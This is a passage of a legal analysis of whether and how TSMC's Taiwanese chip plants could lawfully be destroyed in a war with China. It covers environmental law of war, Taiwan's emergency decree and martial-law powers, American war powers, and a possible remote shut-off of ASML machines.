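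Some chemicals meet the long-term condition more easily than others. Silane burns to silica, which is essentially sand, and hydrogen fluoride reacts quickly with whatever it touches. But arsenic never breaks down, and some fluorinated compounds in chipmaking chemicals don't break down within a human lifetime. In Taiwan, the American electronics company RCA contaminated the groundwater under its Taoyuan factory with solvents before the factory closed in 1992, and the pollution was still there decades later. That damage was long-term, and severe for the people who drank the water, but not widespread.

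Bombing a single fab is therefore very unlikely to meet all three conditions. A commander still has to find out what the plant holds before reaching that conclusion. The ICRC says that armed forces must inform themselves about the likely effects of their actions and judge them by current science rather than by what people knew in 1977.

### The American objections

China is a party to the Protocol, but the United States and Taiwan are not, so it matters whether the ban is also customary law. The ICRC believes it is, but accepts that the United States appears to be a "persistent objector", a state that has opposed a customary rule consistently enough not to be bound by it. Others doubt that the custom exists. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the provisions powerful constraints for the states "having subscribed" to them. Dam-de Jong (2013), in *International law and governance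 of natural resources in conflict and post-conflict situations*, reads this wording as a sign that the provisions bind only the treaty's parties.

When the United States signed the Protocol in 1977, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, expected these articles to have no significant military impact, according to *Protecting the environment in armed conflict* (Biggerstaff and Schmitt, 2023). By 1985 the chiefs were less sure. They worried that sinking oil tankers or ships carrying hazardous chemicals might cause the kind of damage the articles forbid, but they still found the articles "militarily acceptable" on certain conditions.

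The Pentagon currently holds that environmental harm makes a weapon or method unlawful only if the harm is "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. A large enough advantage could therefore justify even widespread, long-term and severe damage. The United States also protects nature mainly for its use to people. It counts farmland or a fishing river as a civilian object, but not necessarily a remote hillside. The ICRC treats every part of the environment as civilian unless it becomes a military objective.

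The second disagreement would matter little around a Taiwanese fab, because people use almost all the nearby land and water for farming, drinking or housing. The first would matter more, but only if the damage reached a level that destroying a fab probably can't cause.

The United States accepts some limits. Biggerstaff and Schmitt note that it considers wanton destruction of the environment illegal, and that it accused Iraq of this in 1991 for setting fire to Kuwait's oil wells and pouring millions of barrels of oil into the Persian Gulf. It also accepts a duty to take practicable precautions to limit damage to civilian objects. An American pilot who burst an acid tank for no military reason would break rules that the United States recognises.

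### Why Article 56 leaves out chemical stores

Article 56 of the Protocol protects "works and installations containing dangerous forces". It generally forbids attacking one, even when it is a military objective, if the attack might release those forces and cause severe civilian losses. The article covers only dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. According to the ICRC, the drafters could not agree on adding others. Bagheri (2023) points out in *The legal limits to the destruction of natural resources* that refineries and oil stores are not covered. A fab's gas bunker is plainly not covered either.

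Article 56 could still apply to a fab next to a dam, because it also restricts attacks on military objectives near the three listed types of installation. But the restriction would apply only if the attack threatened the dam itself, and a missile that hit a fab a kilometre or two from a reservoir would be unlikely to do that.

Such a narrow list is hard to defend on humanitarian grounds. Article 56 did not cover the water-treatment works in eastern Ukraine that stored liquefied chlorine, though shells landed around them during the fighting in 2017. According to the ICRC, experts warned that a release could kill anyone within 200 metres and seriously harm people up to 2.4 kilometres away.

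In June 2025 Israel bombed Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site. The International Atomic Energy Agency warned that hydrogen fluoride, which fabs also use, and toxic uranium compounds might have spread inside the damaged facility, although radiation levels outside stayed normal. Neither Israel nor Iran is a party to the Protocol, and Article 56 would not have covered Natanz anyway, because the site enriches uranium and doesn't generate electricity.

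The ICRC tries to fill this gap with "particular care", which it considers a customary duty for anyone attacking a dam, a dyke or a nuclear power station. This means explicitly weighing the risk of a release, taking every necessary precaution and perhaps requiring a more senior officer to approve the strike. For chemical plants and refineries, the ICRC only recommends the same care. Even for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, Bagheri notes that the United States opposes Article 56 and denies that it is customary law.

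A commander attacking a fab would still be wise to follow the recommendation to take particular care. The ordinary rules on proportionality and precautions already require an attacker to consider a foreseeable gas cloud, so taking particular care would mostly mean applying those rules properly.

### NATO's bombing of Pančevo

The best-known modern case of bombing chemical plants is NATO's 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia. On 15 and 18 April, aircraft hit the industrial complex at Pančevo, 15 kilometres north-east of Belgrade, which included a petrochemical plant, a fertiliser plant and an oil refinery. According to a report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (1999), which strongly opposed the war, all three were within hundreds of metres of homes, and the chemicals present included chlorine and vinyl chloride. The UN Environment Programme later estimated that about 2,100 tonnes of ethylene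 dichloride, a toxic solvent, had leaked and 460 tonnes of vinyl chloride had burned.

The *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), by the ICTY committee that examined the bombing of the Belgrade television building, also covers Pančevo. It lists no reported civilian casualties from the two attacks there. It quotes the UN investigators' conclusion that the war had not caused an environmental catastrophe across the Balkans, but also their warning that pollution at some sites was serious and threatened human health. Pančevo was one of four "hot spots" that needed immediate action. Some of the contamination was older than the war.

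The committee concluded that the damage did not reach the Protocol's threshold and advised the prosecutor not to investigate it. It was judging the whole campaign on limited evidence, since it did not visit Yugoslavia, had few independent sources on the pollution, and admitted that a year was too short to measure long-term effects. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research later studied Pančevo and a bombed car factory. According to Down To Earth, its 2002 report warned that precision strikes on industrial sites could have long-term health effects and might violate humanitarian law.

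Still, if leaks of thousands of tonnes at Pančevo did not meet the threshold, a leak from a fab's smaller stores is unlikely to. The comparison isn't exact, because the chemicals are different and a cloud of hydrogen fluoride could kill people much faster than a solvent seeping into the ground. But the proportionality rule covers such deaths, and it has no minimum area or duration.

The committee's remarks on proportionality are more useful for judging a strike on a fab. It thought that an attack known to cause grave environmental harm "may need to confer a very substantial military advantage" to be legitimate. It also said an investigator would need to know whether NATO could reasonably have expected toxic chemicals beside its targets and whether it could have used a less damaging method. An attacker would have good reason to expect hydrofluoric acid in a chip plant.

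### The environmental war crime

Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, if that damage would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated.

This crime is much harder to prove than a breach of Article 35(3). The damage must meet the same three conditions and also be clearly excessive. The commander must have known that the damage would happen, whereas Article 35(3) requires only that it "may be expected". The ICTY committee thought that the word "clearly" limited the crime to cases where the excess was obvious.

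The same article also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian deaths or injuries, whether or not it damages the environment. If a general knew that a strike would send a lethal cloud over an apartment district for a trivial military gain, prosecutors would do better to bring charges over the deaths than over the damage to the soil.

Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court would first have to establish jurisdiction. Neither China nor the United States has joined the court, and Taiwan's disputed status makes it doubtful that Taipei could accept the court's jurisdiction. The Security Council could refer the case, but either China or the United States could veto the referral.

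### When Taiwan demolishes its own plants

A government that demolishes a plant it holds is probably not carrying out an attack, and the ICRC takes the same view of destruction on a party's own territory. Rules that apply only to attacks, such as Article 56 of Additional Protocol I and the environmental war crime, would therefore probably not restrain it. Articles 35(3) and 55 of the Protocol are not limited to attacks.

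Article 35(3) applies to "methods or means of warfare". A method of warfare is a way of fighting, and scorched earth seems to qualify. Blowing up a fab to deny it to the Chinese army would be a small modern example of scorched earth. The 1976 environmental treaty forbids damage to "any other State Party", so a government that harmed only its own land would not break that treaty. Article 35(3) has no such limit and protects the environment as such, which supports applying it to scorched earth on a state's own territory.

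Article 55 may go further. Dam-de Jong reads its duty of care "in warfare" as covering more than methods and means, and as requiring a government to take positive steps against serious damage. The allowance for scorched earth in Article 54(5) does not limit this duty, because it is an exception only to the ban on destroying things civilians need to survive.

| Rule | American or Chinese strike on a fab the enemy holds | Taiwan demolishing a fab it holds |
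|---|---|---|
| Articles 35(3) and 55 | Apply if the treaty or custom binds the attacker, though Washington rejects the custom | Probably apply if they are custom |
| Article 56 | Does not cover fabs | Does not apply |
| Proportionality | Applies, including to a toxic release | Probably does not apply |
| Environmental war crime | Possible in theory, if a court has jurisdiction | Probably not, without an attack |

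If this is right, the law gives Taiwan more freedom to destroy the building than to poison the land around it. The difference is mostly theoretical, because a demolition is no more likely than an air strike to cause damage on the required scale. It is also unclear whether Taiwan's own orders limit environmental damage from demolitions. Its soldiers' pocket card, translated in Articles of War, prohibits "attacks" that cause large-scale, long-term and severe environmental damage, which a soldier could read as not covering demolitions.

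The stricter limits on Taiwan would come from its duty to protect its people's lives and from the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations. A demolition that exposed people on one street to toxic gas could violate both duties, since neither has a threshold of several hundred square kilometres of damage.

Taiwan would break a different rule if it left the tanks full in order to poison soldiers who entered the plant. That would be using a chemical weapon, even though the chemicals were there for making chips, and the law forbids it no matter who controls the plant.

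### Emptying the tanks first

Taiwan could remove much of the danger before a demolition. Workers could truck away the cylinders of arsine and phosphine, use the plant's waste-gas equipment to burn off the silane, and neutralise the hydrofluoric acid with lime, which turns most of it into a fairly harmless solid. It would make sense to remove the cylinders first, because they are small and hold the most poisonous gases.

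Removing the chemicals hastily could make the damage worse. Before the bombing at Pančevo, staff at the fertiliser plant reportedly released about 250 tonnes of ammonia into a canal to prevent a larger disaster if a bomb hit the tank, and dead fish appeared downstream in the Danube. Tankers full of acid would also be dangerous on roads crowded with refugees. A planner would need a destination for each chemical and a realistic estimate of how long removal would take.

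Another weakness of the automatic mechanism that McKinney and Harris suggested is that it would fire as soon as Taiwan confirmed an invasion, while the chemical tanks were still full. If Taiwan instead ran down its chemical stocks during a crisis and destroyed the machines only when Chinese troops came close, it could show that it had taken the safety of the plants' neighbours seriously.

The chemicals in a fab's tanks can determine whether a strike is lawful, even though the attacker usually can't empty the tanks. Suppose a captured fab makes guidance chips for missiles that are hitting Taiwan every night, and the attacker expects a strike to kill 20 workers in the production hall. The strike would probably be lawful. If it would also burst a full acid tank beside the hall and kill 150 people in the nearest apartments, the expected deaths would rise to 170 for the same military gain, and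 the strike would very probably be unlawful. If satellite images and intercepted messages then showed that the operators had emptied the tank, the expected deaths would fall back to 20.

The attacker would also have to consider easier ways of reducing the danger. It could aim at the far end of the hall, or wait until the wind blew away from the town. A warning might give the operators time to close the valves and isolate the tanks. The ICRC adds that scientific uncertainty about environmental effects doesn't excuse an attacker from taking such precautions.

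If China captured a plant, its own duty to protect nearby civilians would extend to the chemicals there. An army running a fab within range of enemy missiles could limit the acid and gas on site to a few days' supply, instead of stockpiling months' worth beside an apartment district.

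## Who could lawfully give the order in Taiwan and the United States

A demolition that endangers nobody could still be unlawful, because a commander needs legal authority to destroy a private company's factory. In Taiwan, that authority could come from an emergency decree, martial law or an ordinary statute. In the United States, presidents of both parties have claimed the power to order limited strikes without asking Congress, and they have stretched that claim considerably since 2025.

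### Taiwan's chain of command

Article 36 of Taiwan's constitution makes the president commander of the armed forces. Under the National Defense Act, the president directs the defence minister, and the chief of the general staff commands the troops on the minister's orders. A demolition order would normally go through all three before it reached an engineer unit near the plant. The premier is outside this chain, but the president needs the agreement of the premier's cabinet to issue an emergency decree or declare martial law.

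Being commander in chief probably doesn't by itself give Taiwan's president the legal authority to order the demolition of TSMC's buildings. The role puts the president in command of the armed forces, but the state needs a basis in law to restrict property rights. Taiwan's military criminal code punishes soldiers who disobey a military order within their superior's authority, so an officer could in theory refuse a demolition order that had no legal basis, though few would want to with Chinese troops approaching.

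The president is also the obvious person to consent to an American strike, and a foreign government can normally rely on a head of state's word. A standing agreement that let American forces destroy private factories would probably have to go to the legislature, because Taiwan's constitutional court held in 1993 that international agreements affecting people's rights and duties generally must.

### Emergency decrees

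Taiwan's constitution originally allowed emergency decrees only while the legislature was in recess, and only for natural disasters, epidemics or grave economic trouble. Later amendments removed those limits. The president, after a cabinet resolution, may now issue a decree and take all measures necessary to avert an imminent danger to the state or the people. The president must submit the decree to the legislature within ten days, and it lapses at once if the legislature refuses to ratify it.

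A decree by Taiwan's president is probably the best legal basis for a demolition. The president could issue it before fighting began, while there was still time to evacuate workers and empty the chemical tanks. It could list the plants, cover the machines as well as the buildings, promise compensation and specify who could cancel the operation.

Taiwan has used the emergency decree power in its present form only once, after the earthquake of September 1999. The constitutional court reviewed that decree in 2002 and held that an emergency decree should ordinarily be detailed enough to carry out without further rules. A one-sentence decree ordering the army to keep advanced technology from the enemy would therefore be open to challenge.

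The legislature has limited control over the decree because it votes after the decree takes effect. Legislators could reject it on the tenth day, but the plants might have been destroyed on the first. The opposition has held a majority since 2024, so a president who wanted lasting political support for a demolition would have good reason to consult its leaders beforehand, although the constitution doesn't require this.

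A presidential decree would not authorize the automatic mechanism that McKinney and Harris suggested. The president can issue one only when danger is imminent, but a device installed in the factories would need legal authority through years of peace. The legislature would have to pass a statute, and would presumably have to debate in public what should trigger the device.

### Three kinds of martial law

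Martial law requires war or rebellion, so it can't be declared in a crisis before the fighting starts. In an investigation of Taiwan's long period of military rule, the Control Yuan, the government watchdog, set out three ways to declare it. The table compares them with an emergency decree.

| Measure | Who acts | The legislature's part |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency decree | President, after a cabinet resolution | Must receive it within ten days |
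| Ordinary martial law | President, after a cabinet resolution | Must approve it first |
| Urgent martial law | President, at the cabinet's request | Must receive it within one month, or on reconvening after a recess |
| Temporary martial law | Senior local commander | Must receive it through the chain of command, with no fixed number of days |

In Taiwan, ordinary martial law needs the legislature's approval before it takes effect, but the urgent and temporary kinds do not. After South Korea's president briefly declared martial law in December 2024, a commentator quoted by the Taipei Times (2024) overlooked these exceptions and said that a declaration in Taiwan could take effect only after the legislature approved it.

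The same week, an opposition legislator proposed cancelling any declaration that the legislature did not ratify within 56 hours, according to another Taipei Times (2024) report. She argued that a president could abuse the existing one-month period. Hioe replied that a very short deadline would let opposition politicians block martial law in wartime by stalling the vote. No such amendment appears to have passed. Such an amendment would make little difference to a demolition, since engineers could finish it well within 56 hours.

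Fairly junior officers can declare temporary martial law. If an enemy suddenly attacks or surrounds an area, the senior commander there may declare it. If there is no such commander, the head of a unit stationed there may do so if the unit is of regimental size or larger. A colonel in Hsinchu who had lost contact with Taipei could therefore gain martial-law powers over the city and its fabs. The colonel would have to report the declaration quickly up the chain of command for the legislature to ratify.

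Taiwan's history shows why formal documents would matter. In November 1949, as the government was losing the civil war on the mainland, the cabinet resolved to put the whole country, including Taiwan, under martial law as a combat area. The acting president left that month for Hong Kong and then the United States. The legislature ratified the measure in March 1950, but decades later investigators could find no presidential proclamation. The president's office assumed it had gone missing on the mainland.

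Constitutional scholars told the Control Yuan that without a proclamation the declaration would lack formal legal effect. That cast doubt on the military courts' jurisdiction and on their confiscations of property. If a retreating government blew up TSMC's plants, the company's owners could face similar doubt about whether the order had legal effect, so the government would be wise to send signed copies of it abroad.

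### What a commander may destroy under Article 11

Article 11 of the Martial Law Act lists the powers of the highest commander in a martial-law area. Many are over civilian life, and an account in the library of the Asia Pacific Forum, a network of human rights institutions, mentions powers to ban assemblies and strikes, open mail and restrict religious activities. The tenth item lets the commander destroy private real property when martial law makes this unavoidable, and requires "appropriate" compensation (酌量補償).

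A commander may, in principle, demolish a privately owned fab. The Chinese word for "unavoidable", 不得已, implies that the commander has no acceptable alternative, such as removing the critical parts.

The item also covers only real property, which Taiwan's Civil Code defines as land and things fixed to it. A fab's building qualifies, but most of the fab's value is in its machines, and an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine that TSMC could unbolt and move is probably personal property. The next item lets the commander register goods and resources that the military could use, stop people from taking them out of the area and requisition them at a fair price, but it doesn't mention destroying them. A government lawyer could argue that the power to destroy a building must include its contents. TSMC's lawyers could answer that courts should read emergency powers over property narrowly, and that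 the legislature dealt with goods separately. An emergency decree could settle the matter by explicitly covering the machines.

The compensation clause is more generous than the Caltex ruling because it gives the owner a legal right to some compensation. But "appropriate" compensation is a looser standard than the fair price promised for requisitioned goods, and the act sets no formula. A court could reasonably award less than the plant's full value, especially if Chinese troops would otherwise have captured it the next day.

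A commander with this power remains subject to the chain of command. If the defence minister told the colonel in Hsinchu to wait and the colonel set off the charges anyway, the demolition might fall within Article 11, but the colonel would still have disobeyed an order.

### Succession in wartime

The vice president becomes president if the president dies, and acts as president if the president is alive but can't do the job. If neither can serve, the premier would act as president until voters could elect a new president and vice president, which might be impossible during an invasion. The constitution names nobody after the premier. A deputy premier can stand in for a dead premier, but it is doubtful whether an acting premier could also act as president.

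Capture creates a different problem because a captured president would still hold office. The constitution covers a president who is unable to perform the duties, but it has no procedure for deciding when that is the case. The vice president and cabinet would probably just announce it. Until they did, officers might receive a broadcast in the president's voice telling them to leave the fabs alone, with no way to know whether it was genuine or coerced. Coerced orders shouldn't bind anyone, but officers need to know in advance whose orders to follow instead.

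A decree or declaration of martial law already in force wouldn't end if the president died, which is another reason to make the decree detailed. It could list, in order, several officials who may give the final instruction, and require two of them to confirm it. Otherwise, if the leadership disappeared in the first hours, the decision could fall to local commanders using temporary martial law, who would know the least about whether the war was lost.

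### Gaps in the mobilization act

Taiwan's All-out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act mainly covers preparation. Under it, government bodies count the people, supplies and facilities the country would need in a war and practise using them. Actual mobilization begins when the president issues an emergency decree.

In February 2023 the Ministry of National Defense (2023) acknowledged that the act's provisions on "command chains after mobilization as well as timely requisition are insufficient". The Taipei Times described the ministry's view in stronger terms, reporting that the law lacked a chain of command and a legal basis for wartime expropriation. The ministry had drafted amendments but shelved them after a public outcry over censorship and the possible use of students to make military supplies.

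Even a complete requisition law might not authorize destroying the plants, because requisition means taking property to use it. The Ministry of National Defense's *Military Mobilization*, an official outline updated in September 2026, describes plans to turn civilian factories over to wartime production and emergency repairs but contains nothing about destroying them.

The rules for drills are much more precise. Under a 2020 regulation on requisitions for exercises, an agency that wants to borrow a warehouse or a research facility must have its plan reviewed, get approval from a cabinet-level mobilization board and issue the papers at least 20 days ahead. The Ministry of Justice lists 71 defence laws and regulations in English, including one on paying for damage from landmines. None has a title that suggests rules for demolishing factories, though the texts may still contain some. The legislature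 could fill the gap with a short statute setting out who decides, what they must consider and how much the owner gets.

### Orders to protect key infrastructure

The pocket card for Taiwan's revised rules of engagement, translated in Articles of War, lets soldiers use force to protect "designated key infrastructure", which it elsewhere contrasts with military objectives. The card doesn't say which sites the government has designated, but Taiwan's general plans for critical infrastructure include its science parks, where many of TSMC's plants are. Soldiers guarding a fab could therefore reasonably think their job was to protect it, not destroy it.

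Protecting a plant from Chinese commandos doesn't rule out destroying it later, but the change of mission would need a clear order. Superiors could give one under the card, which lets them write additional rules for each unit and task. Without such rules, the plant's guards might shoot at the demolition team.

Tsai, McLaughlin and Nasu, the three law professors who translated the card, thought its ban on attacking civilian objects could confuse Taiwanese troops, who might well have to destroy objects on their own side to hamper an invader. They recommended telling soldiers that such destruction isn't an "attack", as long as it rests on appropriate orders and military necessity. That advice would help, but soldiers would also need to be told that they must still get the workers out.

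The 2023 revision gave local commanders more freedom to act without waiting for Taipei. They may respond to a Chinese "first move" into Taiwan's airspace or waters before anyone has fired. The paper argues that this makes sense because China would probably try to cut communications and paralyse political decisions. But the authority is for defending against enemy forces, and it would be a stretch to read it as permission to destroy a Taiwanese company.

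*Lawfare as Deterrence in Taiwan Contingencies* (Hsu 2026) argues for setting clear legal standards before a crisis. Hsu, a judge in the national security and military division of the Taipei District Court, warns that Taiwan could lose foreign support over a single legal error at a crucial moment. A colonel's order to destroy the world's main source of advanced chips, given without clear authority, might be such an error.

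### What TSMC's managers could do

A company may ordinarily switch off, dismantle or scrap its own equipment. TSMC's managers wouldn't need a government order to shut down production lines, erase machine settings or send photomasks abroad, if they had authority within the company and followed export rules. They would owe TSMC a duty of loyalty and care, and shareholders could sue over reckless losses. In an invasion, managers could reply that an orderly shutdown protected staff and the company's secrets.

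Someone who burns or blows up their own building can still be guilty of endangering the public, and releasing toxic chemicals can be a separate crime. Taiwan's criminal code excuses a person who acts to avert an imminent danger to life or property, but only if the act was unavoidable and not excessive. Workers who poured acid over a lithography machine without permission could be charged with damaging their employer's property, even if their motives were patriotic.

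Managers would have a harder choice once Chinese troops held the plant. They could refuse to help run it, and the law of occupation would bar China from making them do work that involved them in military operations against Taiwan. But China could prosecute them if they sabotaged the machines. Leaving would be safer and might work nearly as well, since a fab needs its engineers.

Article 11 gives the commander a power to destroy, so TSMC couldn't lawfully obstruct soldiers sent to destroy its plants. The article doesn't clearly let the commander make an engineer lay the charges. A decree could impose that duty, but only if it were necessary, and soldiers can blow up a building without a process engineer's help. They would need that help to shut off the gas and empty the tanks safely. In Manila in 1941, the US Army solved a similar problem by making an oil company's engineer an officer, and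 he seems to have cooperated. Taiwan would do better to recruit willing engineers in advance than to rely on threats when the order comes.

### The American president's power to strike

American military orders run from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the head of Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gives advice and may pass on orders, but doesn't command forces. Colby, whom the Senate confirmed as under secretary of defense for policy in April 2025, can recommend a plan to destroy TSMC's plants but can't order anyone to carry it out.

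The Constitution makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to declare war. Nearly everyone accepts that a president may fight back against a sudden attack without waiting for Congress to vote. If China had struck Guam, the president could respond at once, and the response could include bombing a captured fab that supplied Chinese forces. The serious disagreement is over whether a president may use force without a vote when nobody has attacked the United States.

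The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, holds that the president may order a military operation without Congress's approval if it serves an important national interest and falls short of "war" in the constitutional sense. In its 2011 opinion on the bombing of Libya, the office said that war usually means "prolonged and substantial military engagements" that expose American personnel to significant risk. In 2018 it applied the test to one night of missile strikes on three Syrian chemical-weapons sites, and also considered whether the strikes were likely to escalate.

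Almost any president could meet the first requirement in TSMC's case, since the office has accepted interests as broad as regional stability. The difficulty is escalation, because a strike on Chinese soldiers inside a captured fab would be an attack on a nuclear power that could hit American ships and bases within the hour. If the expected result is a long war with China, the strike needs Congress's approval even under the executive branch's own test.

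An uninvited strike on a plant that Taiwan still held has the weakest basis in international law, but it could be easier to approve under a test that looks mainly at the risk to Americans, because Taiwan would be unlikely to start a long war with the United States over it. A careful lawyer would object that China might treat American bombs on Taiwan as an intervention and respond.

### Venezuela and Iran

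Recent practice has loosened the test further. In June 2025 Donald Trump ordered the bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites without a vote in Congress, a short raid that a lawyer could defend by analogy with Syria. On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Office of Legal Counsel had concluded in a December 2025 opinion that the operation would not be a war in the constitutional sense, and had found it unnecessary to decide whether the raid complied with international law.

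Because of that omission, the president's lawyers could approve a strike on TSMC under American law while leaving open whether it violated the UN Charter. Someone else in the government, perhaps at the State Department, would have to raise the issue, and the president could overrule them.

The Iran war, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, is much harder to reconcile with the older opinions. Congress had not authorised it. The bombing killed Iran's supreme leader and continued for more than five weeks, and Iranian missiles and drones hit American bases across the Gulf. This seems clearly to have been a prolonged and substantial engagement with significant risk to Americans.

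A president who could start the Iran war alone would hardly feel obliged to ask Congress about a single strike on a chip plant. But such a precedent shows only what a president did and Congress tolerated, not that a court found it lawful. Judges have mostly avoided the question. In 2000, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that members of Congress had no standing to sue over the bombing of Yugoslavia. The Iran war is also a weak precedent for choosing to fight China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

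### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973. It requires the president to consult Congress before sending forces into hostilities "in every possible instance" and to report within 48 hours. The president must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if their safety requires it, unless Congress has approved the operation.

These deadlines have little effect on a ten-minute strike, because the fab would be destroyed before the report was due. The resolution also declares that presidents may enter hostilities only with Congress's approval or after an attack on the United States or its forces, but the executive branch has long treated that passage as a statement of opinion, not a binding limit.

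The Trump administration has also read the deadlines narrowly. When its campaign of strikes on suspected drug boats passed 60 days in late 2025, it argued that these were not "hostilities" because the people on the boats could not endanger American forces. A similar argument could cover missiles fired from a distance at an undefended Taiwanese factory, but it would fail if Chinese or Taiwanese air defences shot back.

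In early March, both chambers voted down attempts to stop the Iran war. As the 60 days ran out at the beginning of May, the administration argued that a ceasefire in April had ended or paused the hostilities. If Congress had passed one of the measures, Trump could have vetoed it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Congress's most reliable chance to prevent the destruction of TSMC's plants would come before a war, when it could forbid the Pentagon to spend money on striking a plant in Taiwanese hands. A president might call such a ban unconstitutional, but the officers asked to carry out the strike would at least know that Congress had forbidden it.

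### Why the Taiwan Relations Act doesn't settle it

When the United States broke off official relations with Taiwan in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act to govern unofficial ones. The act says that any attempt to decide Taiwan's future by force would be of "grave concern", and it commits the United States to supplying defensive weapons. The president must inform Congress of any threat to Taiwan, and the two must decide how to respond "in accordance with constitutional processes".

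That wording neither requires nor authorises a military response. It leaves the president with whatever power the Constitution gives. Under the War Powers Resolution, nobody may infer permission to enter hostilities from a statute that doesn't specifically grant it. Some members of Congress have introduced bills that would authorise force to defend Taiwan, which they wouldn't need if the 1979 act already did so.

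The act is an especially poor basis for bombing TSMC. It states a policy of maintaining America's capacity to resist force that would jeopardise "the social or economic system" of the people on Taiwan, and an uninvited strike on the island's largest company would itself jeopardise that system.

If Congress did authorise a war to defend Taiwan, the wording would matter. Permission to use all necessary force against China would cover destroying a captured plant that supplied Chinese troops. It would be hard to read the same words as covering a plant that Taiwanese soldiers were guarding.

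### Refusing an unlawful order

American service members must obey lawful orders, and military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it directs an obvious crime. Someone who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless they knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. Lieutenant William Calley claimed to be following orders when his platoon murdered villagers at My Lai in 1968, but a court-martial convicted him. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual gives an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order.

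Most orders to bomb a fab wouldn't be that clear. A pilot would get coordinates, a time and perhaps a line describing the target as a missile-component factory. The pilot couldn't check where the chips went and would be entitled to rely on the people who had checked. But an intelligence officer who knew that the plant was idle, or a lawyer who had seen an estimate of 400 workers inside and no military use, could recognise an order to attack civilians and would have to refuse to take part.

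A pilot generally couldn't refuse an order merely because Congress hadn't voted or because the war violated the UN Charter. American courts have treated those as questions for political leaders, and international law holds leaders responsible for starting an illegal war, not the soldiers who fight it. So even if bombing an empty Taiwanese plant without Taiwan's consent plainly violated the Charter, the bomber crew might not have to refuse the order.

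Refusal has also become politically dangerous. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video reminding service members that they can refuse illegal orders. Trump called it seditious. Hegseth then tried to punish one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, but a federal judge blocked the move in February 2026. Hegseth had already dismissed the top lawyers of the army and air force in February 2025. The duty to refuse has not changed, but an officer who doubts that a target is lawful might now be less sure of getting independent legal advice.

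### ASML and the Dutch government

The remote shut-off would involve a third government, the Dutch, which has already run an exercise on using it, according to the Bloomberg report that McKinney cites. In May 2024 Taiwan's new technology minister implied that the shut-off command could travel over the internet. McKinney thinks involving a third party makes the threat more believable.

More than one country's law would govern the act. ASML's staff would probably send the command from the Netherlands, so Dutch law would determine whether the company could send it and whether ministers could compel it to. The Dutch government can refuse export licences for advanced chipmaking machines, but that power doesn't extend to disabling machines that customers already own. In September 2025 it used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen.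 That law is meant to keep essential goods available, so it would be an awkward basis for disabling machines. Ministers might need emergency legislation, or they could ask ASML to act voluntarily.

Taiwanese law would apply too, because the damage would happen in Taiwan. Interfering with another person's computer system without permission is a crime there, and the machines belong to TSMC. TSMC could give permission in its contract with ASML or when the shut-off is needed. If it refused, Taiwan's government could try to authorise the shut-off by emergency decree. ASML would want the government's authorisation in writing, since TSMC is one of its largest customers and could otherwise sue it.

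The United States has influence over ASML because its machines contain American technology, including light sources that an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego. Washington could forbid the company from sending American parts or technicians to a captured plant, but it has no obvious power to order a Dutch company to break a machine in Taiwan.

The Netherlands would not normally be responsible under international law if ASML acted by itself, but it would be if ministers had instructed the company. Ministers would then need Taipei's consent for machines in Taiwanese hands. For machines that China had captured, they would have to decide whether they were willing to take part in a war with China. A peacetime agreement between Taipei, The Hague, TSMC and ASML could settle who sends the command and at whose request.
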